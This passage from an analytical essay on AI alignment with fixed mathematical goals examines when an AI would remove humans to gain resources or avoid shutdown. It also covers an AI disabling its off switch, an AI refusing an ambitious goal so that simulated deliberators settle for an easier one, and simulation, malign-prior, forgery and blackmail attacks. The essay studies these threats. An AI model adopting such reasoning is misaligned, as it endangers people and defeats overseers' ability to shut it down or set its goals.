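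Everitt and colleagues left future experiments to test whether their designs work as practical learning algorithms and whether training can make an agent's beliefs easy to read. The self-modification theorem also needs to be extended, because it assumes that the agent knows exactly how each action would change the agent itself. A real agent would have to learn this, perhaps by making some of the changes.

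Limited computing power adds a difficulty that ideal agents don't face, because a limited agent has to modify its own memory. It deletes old results to make room, compresses others, and replaces slow estimation methods with faster ones. Each of these changes can alter its stored beliefs without any new evidence, and many are improvements. Hibbard observes that an agent can't use its present model to foresee that another model would predict better. It has to compare the models on past events. For mathematics, this means testing a new method on questions the agent has already settled, which may be much easier than the one that defines its goal.

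## Removing humans who play no part in the goal

People can switch off an agent's hardware, use electricity that it wants, or build a rival to it. A capable agent with almost any goal might see these as reasons to remove them. A mathematically fixed goal in which people play no part adds no new reason to remove them, but it takes away one of the usual reasons to keep them around.

An AI that takes instructions from a live user has an incentive to keep the user alive and able to answer, at least until it can forge the answers. An AI with a fixed goal gains nothing by manipulating people, but it also doesn't need their answers. The person in Christiano's recording could die the day after making it without affecting U.

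Removal here means killing people or leaving them permanently unable to affect the agent. It includes deaths that the agent foresees but doesn't intend, such as those caused by taking the sunlight that crops need. Leake's prediction that QACI's AI would kill everyone if it were not in a box could come true through deliberate killing or as a side effect.

### A model of regions and resources

Some writers expect powerful AIs to leave humanity alone because the universe has plenty of resources elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model that bears on this. It divides the universe into separate regions. At each step, the agent shares out its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there. Its action changes the region's state and may yield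 new resources, which it can then use anywhere. Resources can be matter and energy, but also technology. The agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the final states of the regions,

U = Σ Uᵢ(sᵢ), summed over all regions i,

and the agent follows whichever strategy makes U highest.

The agent is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ has the same value for every state the region could be in. A "cheap lunch" is a way of acting in a region that always returns at least the resources the agent put in and at some point returns more. The intended example is solar panels, which take energy to build but later return it.

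Let u be the most utility the agent can get from all the other regions without using resources from region i. Suppose that a cheap lunch in region i would yield enough resources for the agent to get more than u from the other regions. The main theorem is that if the agent is indifferent to region i, every optimal strategy involves taking resources from it. This is because region i adds the same constant to the agent's utility whatever happens there, so the agent does better by using the cheap lunch than by taking nothing from region i and getting at most u elsewhere.

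Another theorem covers agents that do care about the region. If the region's state can change the agent's utility by at most Δuᵢ, the result still holds whenever the extra resources let the agent get more than u + Δuᵢ utility elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which ruins it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region. Suppose there are two regions of four bits each. The bits in the agent's favored region all start as 0, and each 1 there is worth one point. People live in the other region, where 1s are worth nothing to the agent. If the agent leaves the people's region alone, the best it can do is burn two bits in its favored region to set the other two to 1, for a score of 2. If it burns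 the people's four bits instead, it can set all four bits in its favored region to 1 and score 4.

Caring a little about the people isn't enough to make the agent spare them. If their bits all start as 1 and each is worth 0.4 to the agent, sparing them gives 2 + 1.6 = 3.6, so the agent still burns them. At 0.6 each, sparing them gives 4.4, so it leaves them alone, but only because their bits were already the way it wanted them. If the people preferred a pattern with some 0s, the agent would flip those to 1s whenever it had energy to spare.

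An agent with an answer-only goal is indifferent to nearly the whole universe, because only the state of its own output affects its score. The theorem therefore applies to every region whose resources would improve the answer.

However, the conclusion is weaker than it may look, because an agent "takes resources" in the theorem's sense even if it only puts up one solar panel in a desert or profits from trading with the people who live there. The toy agent strips regions bare because every bit is fuel and it gives up nothing by burning one. For the real Earth, Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that a square meter of land receives about 10^7 joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10^8 joules in living matter, or roughly ten days' worth of sunlight. They think it implausible that collecting this energy would use more than it yields. Richer sources elsewhere would not change the argument, because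 the agent can use both.

The model also leaves out much of what matters for a fixed mathematical goal. Its agent stands outside the universe, so nobody can switch it off, and it finds the best strategy without effort, so it never needs computing power to work out its goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that a version with limited agents might reveal incentives to acquire computing power and information about hard logical truths, which are the incentives a fixed goal creates.

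In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson ask what a model must contain to be informative about whether extreme optimization would kill everyone. Among other things, it needs outcomes that represent extinction, and some way for the agent to get around restrictions, such as other agents that respond flexibly to what it does. They also point out that people would probably object to large changes in their environment even if they could survive them, which might give an AI a reason to act first. People modeled as bits in a row can't object, so a fuller account has to include what people might do to the agent and what the agent would lose by fighting them.

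### Thorstad's critique

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that theorems of this kind show that AIs would disempower humanity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he accepts Gallow's distinction between what would help an agent and what it would pursue. He says the argument for catastrophe also needs a stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An argument that AIs would take everything therefore has to show that they have no comparable values, or hold them too weakly to be restrained by them.

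Thorstad's main target is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It states that if a goal's rewards are shuffled among the possible outcomes in every way, most of the resulting goals favor keeping options open over being shut down. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "shut down" outcome with a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. The network offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the same reasoning most agents should choose to go there. If a sophisticated agent would treat all those states as much the same, then counting outcomes is a poor guide to its behavior. He adds that an agent acts on the goal it has, and perhaps could not easily have had one of the shuffled versions.

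Like Gallow's result, these objections have little bearing on fixed goals, because designers choose such a goal instead of drawing it at random.

An earlier version of the paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), deals with the regions model directly. Thorstad grants that an AI with no concern for humanity would treat humanity badly, just as he grinds coffee beans without a thought for their welfare. He objects that this was already obvious, and that the model gives no reason to expect AIs to care so little. Designers could give the people's region a large weight, make the agent risk-averse, cap its utility, or have it discount any plan that people would probably judge catastrophic.

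The concession about coffee beans is enough for the argument to hold for an answer-only goal. The agent has no sense of fairness to weigh against a better answer. An upper bound on utility doesn't help, since QACI's scores already lie between 0 and 1, and even a small gain is enough reason to act if nothing counts against it. Giving weight to the people's region would help, but the goal would then no longer be answer-only.

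Thorstad's objection is much stronger against the claim that an AI with a world-scoring goal would remove people. Christiano's simulated deliberator sets the weights, and a deliberator who resembles an ordinary person would presumably give living people a high weight. In the 2026 paper, Thorstad reports telling the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. But he accepts that goals could easily go badly wrong if designers had to write them formally and hard-code them. Designers of a fixed mathematical goal do both, and Orthogonal wants an AI that would pursue any formal goal it received.

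### Weighing removal against sparing people

The reasons on each side can go into one inequality. Removing people pays when

R + T > I + C + p × L.

All the terms are shares of the best score the agent could get:

- R is the value of the resources and time it gains.
- T is the risk that it avoids by removing people instead of dealing with them in the best other way.
- I is the value of the information that living people could still give it.
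- C is the cost of the conflict, including the risk of losing.
- p is the probability, by the agent's own estimate, that its goal will turn out to value living people.
- L is how much of its score it would then lose if they were gone.

An estimate of R comes from a debate about a broader question. Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argued that an AI wholly indifferent to people would kill them, both for the energy in the biosphere and because people who have built one superintelligence could build another. Christiano replied in the comments that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by perhaps a billionth to a trillionth. The upper figure fits the fraction of the Sun's light that the Earth intercepts, which is about 4.5 × 10^−10 according to MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. That essay, by Yudkowsky, compares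 sparing the Earth to a man with $170 billion giving away $77. The man still won't give away this trivial sum for a purpose he has no interest in.

Christiano instead concluded from the same small number that even a tiny preference for people's survival would outweigh the resources needed to spare them. Most people would spend far more than $100 a year, about a trillionth of humanity's income, on preserving the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in. The two positions are compatible, because Soares's essay assumes complete indifference. Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like humans, though it might prefer to build an improved imitation of them.

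If the score rises in proportion to resources, R is at most 10^−9, and it is smaller still when returns to computing power diminish. This example assumes that people pose no threat, and it leaves out information and conflict for now. Suppose an agent with a world-scoring goal thinks there is only a 1% chance that its goal values living people, and that if it does, killing them would lose the agent a thousandth of its score. The last term is then 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, at least 10,000 times as large as R, so the agent spares them.

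Suppose there is also a 1% chance that people will shut the agent down before it achieves anything, and that it would otherwise expect nearly the full score. T is then about 0.01, which is ten million times the upper estimate of R and ten billion times the lower one, so the result reverses. If L is a thousandth, people would not be protected even if the agent were certain that they have value under its goal.

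| Type of goal | Threat from people | R + T | p × L | Does removal pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World-scoring, p = 1%, L = 0.001 | None | 0.000000001 | 0.00001 | No |
| World-scoring, p = 1%, L = 0.001 | 1% | About 0.01 | 0.00001 | Yes |
| World-scoring, p = 50%, L = 0.1 | 1% | About 0.01 | 0.05 | No |
| Answer-only | None | 0.000000001 | 0 | Yes |
| Answer-only | 1% | About 0.01 | 0 | Yes |

The resource estimate, which took up much of the debate, therefore hardly matters once there is a serious threat. But T includes only the risk that the agent can't avoid by easier means. Soares thought that killing people would be easier than monitoring them, since they would keep trying to subvert the monitoring. A commenter answered that several superintelligent guards for every person would use far less than a trillionth of an advanced AI's resources. Another pointed out that the AI could destroy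 people's technology instead, since eight billion people without it would not build a rival soon. Many would die anyway, because most people depend on global supply chains. If the commenters are right, T is close to zero for an AI that has already won.

An AI that has not yet won has to consider C. If people have a 1% chance of shutting it down, but an attack on them has a 5% chance of failing and getting the AI destroyed, it does better to leave them alone. An AI is dangerous when it is strong enough to expect an easy victory but too weak to make people harmless more gently. Christiano likewise thought that weak AIs might kill many people during a takeover because they could not otherwise be sure of their own safety.

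Time can also matter more than resources. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI's expansion by about a month. This delay is negligible for an AI with no rivals, but if another AI has a 1% chance per year of destroying it, a month's delay reduces its score by about 0.0008 of the total, nearly a million times the upper estimate of R. Christiano considered conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die out after a takeover, because a few days' lead could give one of them a much larger share of everything.

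Trade could in principle give an AI another reason to spare people. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky replies in the MIRI essay that this result assumes both countries go on existing. It doesn't imply that a person's work is worth more to an AI than what the AI could make with the sunlight and land that keep the person alive. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

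### Why the last term depends on the type of goal

The term p × L protects people only if the goal is world-scoring. Suppose the person in QACI's interval would give the top score to a program that cures diseases and keeps the peace for eight billion people. The AI gets the same score for returning that program whether those people are still alive or died while it was working the program out, so L is zero, and p × L is zero for every value of p. The AI may be certain that the person in the interval would be horrified by their deaths. This helps it predict how the person would score actions, but gives it no reason to spare anyone.

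In the debate, Christiano said he knew of no concrete example of an intelligent system that would robustly not care about people at all. An AI that sincerely pursued an answer-only goal would be one by construction. (A trained system might pick up other preferences that its designers never specified, and then the tiny preference in Christiano's argument could be enough to save people if they posed no threat.)

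A world-scoring goal doesn't guarantee a large L either. If a deliberator simply adds up lives and expects the future to hold 10^20 of them, the eight billion people alive today make up less than 10^−10 of the total, so even with p = 1 the last term would be smaller than the upper estimate of R. People are much safer if the deliberator also holds that killing is wrong in itself, or that those already alive have a special claim. L is also smaller if the agent expects to revive the people it kills and its goal counts the revived people as the same ones. Some participants in the debate thought that an AI might store everyone's brain states, which could allow this.

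### People as evidence about the deliberators

Human behavior is evidence about the person in Christiano's or Leake's definition, so under either type of goal the agent has a reason to keep people around. Even a weak reason can outweigh R. If there is only a one-in-a-million chance that people will later help the agent correct an error worth 1% of its score, then I is 10^−8, ten times the upper estimate of R. Only a much larger I would outweigh a 1% threat.

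Recordings could replace living people as a source of information, so I counts only the information that the agent can't get from diaries, videos or brain scans. A commenter on Soares's essay suggested that an AI might value the information in people more than the energy in their atoms. The reply was that an AI looking for information would at least stop people from interfering with its instruments, and might well take their brains apart to scan them. It would leave them free only if it wanted to know how free people behave and couldn't simulate them well enough to find out.

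This objection is particularly strong for a fixed goal, because the person in the definition lived at a particular time. Someone who sat at the QACI desk ten years ago has changed since, but their emails from that week still record what they were like then. The agent could probably also learn nearly as much from a few thousand living subjects as from eight billion. But a recording contains answers only to questions that somebody asked. To infer other answers from it, the agent needs a good model of the person's mind, which is a large part of what it is trying to work out under Christiano's goal or QACI's. Living people are therefore most useful to the agent early on, while its models of them are poor.

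People's objections can also be useful evidence for the agent. Suppose an agent thinks a plan has a 60% chance of adding 1 point to its score and a 40% chance of taking 1 away. If it disables its off switch and goes ahead, it expects to gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points. If it leaves the switch alone and people stop it exactly when the plan is bad, it expects to gain 0.6. But if people would stop half of all plans at random, it expects only 0.1 from leaving the switch alone, so it does better to disable it.

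With Christiano's goal, people's objections are probably some evidence about the answer, because a human deliberator would object to many of the same things. This makes being stopped less of a loss and lowers T. The effect fades as the agent becomes better than living people at predicting the deliberator. With an answer-only goal, people's objections to the seizure of a data center are no evidence about which output scores highest, so the agent has no such reason to listen.

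### The interval before the agent understands its goal

In an online discussion of QACI, a reader asked how the AI would avoid a catastrophic mistake while it was not yet smart enough to understand its values fully but confident enough in its guesses to do something useful. Leake had acknowledged the same problem. One reply was that an AI would probably be less overconfident than people, because people evolved to believe their own lies to deceive others. The reader was not convinced, since AIs may also learn in social settings, and developers already penalize them for saying things the developers don't like.

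Even good calibration would not make the interval safe. Suppose an agent with a world-scoring goal is still confused about the definition and assigns a probability of 0.001 to the goal valuing living people. If it does, killing them would halve the score, so the expected loss, p × L, is 0.0005. People pose a threat of 1% per year until the agent has worked out its goal, by which time it expects to be secure. Waiting to decide until it knows more is better than removing them now only if the work takes less than about 18 days, because after that the accumulated threat exceeds 0.0005. If the work would take a year, the agent removes them first. It might then discover that it had destroyed half of what it valued, even though it made no error in its reasoning.

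An agent that starts with p at 0.5 would accept the same threat for about 25 years. Without a threat, it would wait even if p were tiny, because it can always take the resources later but may not be able to bring people back. The danger during the interval therefore depends on whether the agent learns to overpower people before it has a reasonable estimate of p.

Thorstad argues that such scenarios face a "wise fool problem" because they assume an AI wise enough to defeat humanity against active opposition but too foolish to grasp why it shouldn't. Language models learn from human writing that people don't want to die, and it is hard to imagine a successor that could outwit everyone on Earth without having learned this. On this view, p would be high long before the AI could do much harm.

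This is a good reason to doubt that the agent would start with p at 0.001 merely because it misunderstood people. But p is the probability that the output of a formula values living people, and even an AI that understood people perfectly could doubt that the formula describes a person. The simplest program that matches Christiano's recording might capture a regularity in the equipment instead of the person's mind. QACI's formula might pick out the wrong block of data in the wrong universe. An AI that suspected such a flaw would be right to lower p, however well it understood human wishes. If the flaw were real, the AI would become more dangerous as it came to understand its goal.

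## Influencing a fixed goal without physical action

An agent cannot causally influence a mathematically fixed goal, but the output of the computation that defines the goal can still depend on what the agent decides. Suppose the simulated deliberators predict how the AI would behave under different goals and choose a goal accordingly. An AI that would behave differently would then have a different goal, even though no signal passes between it and the deliberators. This dependence is called logical control.

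*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares an agent's decision and an accurate prediction of that decision to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and both add 6288 and 1048, anyone who sees 7336 on one display can infer what the other shows. Neither calculator affects the other, but both results depend on the same arithmetic.

### Controlling a program that takes no input

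Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) explains how an agent can control a program whose output depends only on its own code. Its example is Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle in which a player may take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the player would take it alone, and left it empty otherwise.

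Newcomb's problem can be written as a program, world(), that takes no inputs. It runs agent() once to fill the closed box and again to determine which boxes the player takes. It returns 1,000,000 if agent() returns 1 (one box) and 1,000 if agent() returns 2 (both boxes). In a variant, the predictor uses another program, agent2(), which gives the same output as agent() but has very different code. An agent that searched the world for copies of its own code would miss that the prediction depends on its decision, and would take both boxes. Nesov therefore thinks the agent should work out what depends on its decision from the definitions of itself and the world, rather than being given a list of the things it controls.

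The code of world() already settles its output, but the agent doesn't know the output yet. It also doesn't know what agent() returns, and this is a fact it can settle by deciding. So it looks for a proof of a statement such as

if agent() = 1 then world() = 1,000,000, and if agent() = 2 then world() = 1,000.

When it finds the proof, it returns 1, and this makes the output of world() 1,000,000.

Because the agent returns 1, the premise "agent() = 2" is false, and in standard logic a statement with a false premise is true whatever it concludes. "If agent() = 2 then world() = 5,000,000" is therefore true, and an agent that proved it first would take both boxes. Nesov answers that the agent can't normally prove such statements while it is deciding, because it would have to prove in advance which action it won't take. A commenter suggested guaranteeing this by having the agent immediately take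 any action it proves it won't take. The agent will then never find such a proof unless its logic is inconsistent.

### An agent that gets an easier goal

The same reasoning applies when simulated deliberators choose the goal. Suppose they can choose an ambitious goal (ending all disease) or a modest one (ending malaria). The AI scores itself by how much of its goal it achieves, and it would achieve 60% of the ambitious goal or all of the modest one. The deliberators assign a value of 10 to a world where the AI pursues the ambitious goal, 4 to one where it pursues the modest goal, and 0 to one where it does nothing.

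The AI can have a policy of working on whatever goal the computation returns, or of working only if the goal is modest.

| The AI's policy | Value to the deliberators of choosing "ambitious" | Value of choosing "modest" | What they choose | The AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work on either goal | 10 | 4 | Ambitious | 0.6 |
| Work only on the modest goal | 0 | 4 | Modest | 1 |

If the deliberators correctly predict the AI's policy, the AI can prove that the first policy leads to a score of 0.6 and the second to a score of 1. It adopts the second, and the deliberators settle for the modest goal. The AI then ends malaria, as its goal requires. An observer would see nothing wrong, because the AI never has to carry out its refusal.

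The result depends on the AI comparing its scores under different goals, as the riggable child did when choosing between banking and medicine. Telling the AI to judge its policy by its true goal instead doesn't determine which policy it should choose, because each policy looks right by the goal it leads to. If the AI refuses the ambitious goal, its true goal is the modest one, and by that standard the refusal did no harm. If it would have worked on either goal, its true goal is the ambitious one, and refusing would have been a disaster.

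The incentive also weakens if the deliberators might not foresee the policy. If they foresee it with probability q and otherwise choose the ambitious goal, refusing gives the AI an expected score of q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q, so refusing beats a score of 0.6 only if q is above 0.6.

A real AI would have to discover the dependence before it could exploit it. It couldn't do this by running centuries of simulated thought, but it might not need to. *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* describes an agent made of separate modules. One runs a program for a limited number of steps, and another looks for short proofs that two programs give the same output because their code has a similar structure. The second kind of module could show that the deliberators' prediction matches the AI's decision without computing either one.

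### The 2012 exchange

This problem came up almost as soon as Christiano published his formalization, when a participant in the online discussion pointed out that the hypothetical process probably returns a single number, the utility itself, which the AI then tries to control. On this reading, the AI can influence its goal only through logical control. It raises the number by being the kind of agent whose behavior, as the computation describes it, leads to a high value.

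Another participant warned that the AI might use this influence to make the hypothetical human output a definition that is easy to maximize. On reflection, the participant called this a strong argument against indirect normativity, whatever kind of object the human is supposed to output.

The respondent replied that the AI has no control over a program that takes no input from it. They compared this to keeping an AI in a box, but in reverse, because the aim is to keep the AI out of the simulated world. The inner program should take no input at all and return its result blindly. It should also not run the outer AI inside itself, but this adds no new problem because the deliberators should avoid running any dangerous AI there anyway.

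Someone then objected that the simulated researchers would eventually want to let the AI influence them, once they were powerful enough, because that is how they control it. The respondent replied that the AI is supposed to control the utility value, as any agent tries to raise its utility, but should have no control over the researchers while they write the definition of that value. The rejoinder was that this restriction is only a safety rule, which the researchers might decide to drop. They might partly simulate the AI, or reason about what it would do under each definition, to choose well between definitions once they understood enough theory to do this safely. The respondent accepted the point.

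Taking no input can't be a sufficient defense, since Nesov's world() takes none either. The important part of the reply is its requirement that the deliberators not model the AI, but they have good reasons to model it, because people choosing instructions for a machine usually want to know how it will carry them out. The AI gains control only through predictions that would have been different if it had decided differently. The deliberators could therefore safely rely on general expectations that would be the same whatever this particular AI decided, such as that it is very capable and takes its instructions literally.

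The deliberators would be less likely to model the AI if they didn't know they were choosing its goal. Christiano later worked on a definition that refers to people ideally indistinguishable from real ones, so that nobody in it thinks "I must be one of the humans who determine the utility function". QACI can't use this protection. The real file contains noise, so a person who opens it and finds a legible question can conclude they are in the counterfactual. A character in Leake's dialogue worries that this discovery would drive the person mad. The designer character replies that some people understand such situations well enough to act sensibly, which for a hypothetical person means trying to steer the real world.

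### Causal, evidential and updateless agents

Whether an AI would use logical control depends on its decision theory, the rule by which it compares its options.

- **Causal** decision theory recommends the act that causes the best outcome.
- **Evidential** decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news to learn one had taken.
- **Updateless** decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed, recommends the plan for all possible observations that leads to the best outcome, counting everything that depends logically on the plan. The functional decision theory of Yudkowsky and Soares is a close relative, in which the agent asks which output of its own decision procedure would lead to the best outcome.

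In the two-goal example, a causal agent treats the goal as already settled. If the goal is ambitious, working scores 0.6 and refusing scores 0. If it is modest, both policies score 1. The agent therefore works on either goal, and the deliberators, foreseeing this, choose the ambitious one. An updateless agent would refuse the ambitious goal, so the deliberators choose the modest one and the agent scores 1. An evidential agent would also refuse, because learning that it refuses would be evidence that its goal is modest.

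Evidential agents also respond to correlations that don't involve prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a lesion that makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Something similar could happen with a fixed goal. If cautious programmers tend to build AIs that hesitate before acting, and cautious people tend to choose modest goals when simulated as deliberators, then an AI that finds itself hesitating has evidence that its goal is modest.

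Suppose the AI's credence in the modest goal is 0.8 if it hesitates and 0.4 if it starts immediately. Under the modest goal, it scores 0.9 if it hesitates and 1 if it starts immediately. Under the ambitious goal, it scores 0.5 and 0.6 respectively. An evidential agent values hesitating at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 and starting immediately at 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76, so it hesitates, even though this has no effect on its goal and lowers its score by 0.1 under either goal. Causal and updateless agents use the same credence for both options, so they start immediately.

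| Decision theory | When the deliberators foresee the AI's policy | When hesitation is only a sign of a modest goal |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Works on either goal | Starts at once |
| Evidential | Works only on the modest goal | Hesitates |
| Updateless | Works only on the modest goal | Starts at once |

Some versions of evidential decision theory avoid this mistake. If the AI can already observe its own inclination to hesitate, it has learned whatever that inclination reveals about its goal, so it learns nothing more by hesitating.

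A causal agent looks like the safest choice for a fixed goal, but it isn't entirely safe. The deliberators might study the AI by running a copy of it. The AI can't then be sure that it isn't the copy, and what the copy does really does cause the deliberators to choose one goal or the other. If the AI thinks this likely enough, and cares about the resulting score, even a causal agent may refuse. Causal agents also have an incentive to become something else. In Newcomb's problem, they would gladly bind themselves to take one box if they could do it before the predictor makes her prediction. (A causal agent with a fixed goal sees no such opportunity, because no moment in its life comes before the output of a computation.)

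Nobody can yet calculate what an updateless agent would do in a realistic case. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) notes that people can often imagine how the world would look if every instance of an agent's code gave a different output, but that there is no formal theory for determining this from observation and experiment. Nesov's proofs work for programs a few lines long. A commenter on Nesov's post thought the most pressing problem was what to do in worlds too complicated for such proofs. A simulated society deliberating for centuries would be an extreme example.

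Designers might prefer not to pick a decision theory. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano argues that they don't have to if the deliberators rate actions instead of worlds, because the deliberators can then decide how to weigh consequences after long reflection. The deliberators don't need to be wiser than the AI, because a hidden consequence can't affect the AI's choice unless it can foresee that they would care. This avoids committing to a theory that later turns out to be wrong, but Christiano acknowledges that an AI also has to decide things like how to think. While it is still estimating the ratings, it needs some built-in way to choose, which determines whether it tries to influence the ratings.

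### An AI that may be in a simulation

Outsiders can also affect a fixed goal without touching the AI. The goal's definition has to refer to something, such as a person or a file, and outsiders may be able to change what it refers to or what the AI believes it refers to.

Christiano's *Of simulations and inductive definitions* describes an attack on an AI called A, which does each task the way its user would. In a random 1% of cases, the system asks the user to do the task instead. One day A receives a message telling it to run a program P, which creates N copies of A in exactly its present state. Inside P, another program replaces the user and responds to this message by running P. The message also says there is a small probability ε that an attacker is already running P on A's computer.

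If ε is one in a thousand and N is a million, A expects 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 copies of itself inside P, even if it would never run P itself. Only one instance of A is outside, so if A considers itself equally likely to be any of these instances, it is about 99.9% confident that it is inside. Inside P, doing what its "user" would do means running P, so A runs P. A distant civilization could make the same attack by simulating A, without any contact with it.

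In *Of simulations and inductive definitions*, Christiano finds it only superficially decisive as a defense to replace the live user with a fixed program that predicts the user's judgments, and define A's task by that program. If the program takes too much compute to run often, A has to act on its beliefs about what the program would output. A is then safe only if it understands the code well enough to rule out that a simulator has altered the code. Parts of A might also predict their own training signals by assuming they are in a simulation. An AI with Christiano's U or QACI's formula always has to rely on beliefs about the output, since it can never run the whole definition.

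Christiano thought the problem was probably not a deal-breaker. For example, a watchdog system could call in a human whenever it estimates at least a one-in-a-million chance that the human would consider an action a critical failure. The watchdog then needs to assign only about that much probability to being in the real world. He also expected the problem to appear in fairly weak systems long before it could cause a catastrophe.

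A related argument concerns the definition itself. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* is about the starting probabilities AIXI uses, which favor shorter programs. Christiano's definition and QACI rely on a similar preference for simplicity.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) reconstructs the attack as follows. A civilization evolves in a simple universe and wants to influence other universes, so it runs a vast number of simulations of them and interferes just after important decisions. A program that directly describes our world needs our laws of physics, our starting conditions and a pointer to our planet. A program that describes one of the simulations needs the laws and starting conditions of the civilization's universe and a pointer to the simulation. If the two programs are about equally long, the simulations could have far more total weight because there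 are so many of them.

For Christiano's construction, this would mean that the shortest program matching the recording might reproduce the person faithfully until the recording ends and then output whatever the simulators want. That would be the definition's actual output, so the AI wouldn't be mistaken about its goal, and better reasoning would only lead it to that output sooner.

For the attack to work, the simulators' universe has to be simple, and intelligent life has to evolve there fairly early, because specifying a very late time takes a longer program. The simulators also have to care about universes they will never see, have enormous computing power, and perhaps coordinate with rivals attempting the same thing. The hypothesis also loses weight each time an important moment passes without interference. The 2025 essay concludes that the prior probably isn't malign in practice, although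 the argument has no obvious logical flaw. The lack of interference is less reassuring for a recording, because a simulator who waits until the recording ends to interfere will have predicted all of it correctly.

Several people have suggested that a good decision theory would help, because an agent that knows what it values can act as if it were in the real world, where its actions have the most influence. In another online discussion, someone replied that this doesn't help an AI that is still working out its utility function, because the simulators will attack whatever process it uses to do so. An AI with a fixed mathematical goal is in this situation. A commenter on the 2025 essay argued that an agent could refuse to give the simulators what they want, which would leave them no reason to simulate it. Another answered that the agent needs beliefs to recognize that it faces this choice,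 and that a planted hypothesis feels to the agent like any other belief.

### Planted answers in QACI

QACI's formula looks for a person's answer in the future of an altered world. That future may also contain powerful AIs. A character in Leake's dialogue points out that such an AI could fill everything within its reach with data that looks like answers, so that the formula finds those instead of the person's answer. The AI would choose answers that serve its own goals.

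Leake includes AIs that result from QACI among the possible forgers. A forgery by one of them would make the goal depend on what happens after the launch, even though the program behind the formula ignores all input. The formula doesn't need input about those events because it describes whole universes, including the events themselves. The goal relies for protection on the rules about which parts of a universe count.

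One of these rules is that, for each method of finding an answer, the formula counts only the matching states of the world that come soonest after the question. Leake suggests giving the person about a week, and hopes that their answer will usually come before any forgery. The signature on the answer also helps, as do large reference files that identify the right world, such as a copy of Wikipedia.

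Leake distinguishes accidental errors from adversarial ones. If the formula sometimes picks out meaningless data, the resulting scores should largely average out, but forged answers all shift the totals in the same direction. Suppose genuine answers have 60% of the weight, noise has 35% and forgeries have 5%. The genuine scoring functions give action A 0.90 and action B 0.85, while the forged ones give A 0 and B 1. Ignoring the noise, A gets 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.54 and B gets 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.56, so the forgeries change the choice from A to B. They couldn't do this for an action that the person rates at 0.1, which would get only 0.11. With these weights, forgeries can overturn any preference smaller than 0.05 / 0.6, or about 0.083. That could be enough to replace a good program with one that seems almost as good to the person but contains something the forger wants.

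Some sources of forgery remain open problems. If every possible quantum outcome happens in some branch of the universe, an alien superintelligence might be able to produce every possible file, including the random one meant to mark a unique place on Earth. Leake asks for help from people who know more physics. Somebody might also launch a dangerous AI during the counterfactual week, and that AI could write the answer itself. The real week must have passed without such a launch, because otherwise the builders would not have been around to start their own AI. The risk therefore comes mainly from the differences in the altered world, where someone has just read a request to help save it and might try to do so by building an AI.

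The person can guard against accidents by arranging many sessions in a network, so that in later sessions they can notice when an earlier one has failed. This works well if an answer is missing or garbled, but less well against a forger who can write what the person might plausibly have written.

### The blackmail argument

In another online discussion, a participant announced a new argument against indirect normativity and said that Christiano considered it serious. The participant didn't spell it out because it relied on a hypothetical agent threatening people who can reason about it, and the forum banned discussion of such threats. The argument probably ran roughly as follows. The simulated deliberators have powerful computers and plenty of time, so they may work out that some distant agent would do terrible things unless they output the goal it wants. If they take the threat seriously,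 they may give in, and the AI would then pursue the blackmailer's goal.

Yudkowsky, who didn't think Christiano's approach was on the right track, replied that the danger is real but not specific to it. Blackmail could let a remote attacker take over any AI that reasons about logical dependence, whether or not its goal is indirect. It could also affect causal agents that meet others who can credibly commit to carrying out a threat. The remedy would be an equilibrium in which nobody gains by making threats, but he wrote that nobody yet knew how to describe one. Yudkowsky and Soares are more optimistic in their 2017 paper, which states that functional agents resist extortion in blackmail dilemmas because threatening someone who predictably ignores threats achieves nothing.

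The AI that refuses the ambitious goal makes a simple threat of this kind. If the deliberators would choose the ambitious goal whatever they foresaw, refusing would give the AI a score of 0, so an AI that knew their policy would work on either goal. But if the AI would refuse regardless, the deliberators get 0 instead of 4 by insisting on the ambitious goal. Each side does best if the other treats its policy as fixed, and neither moves first in time.

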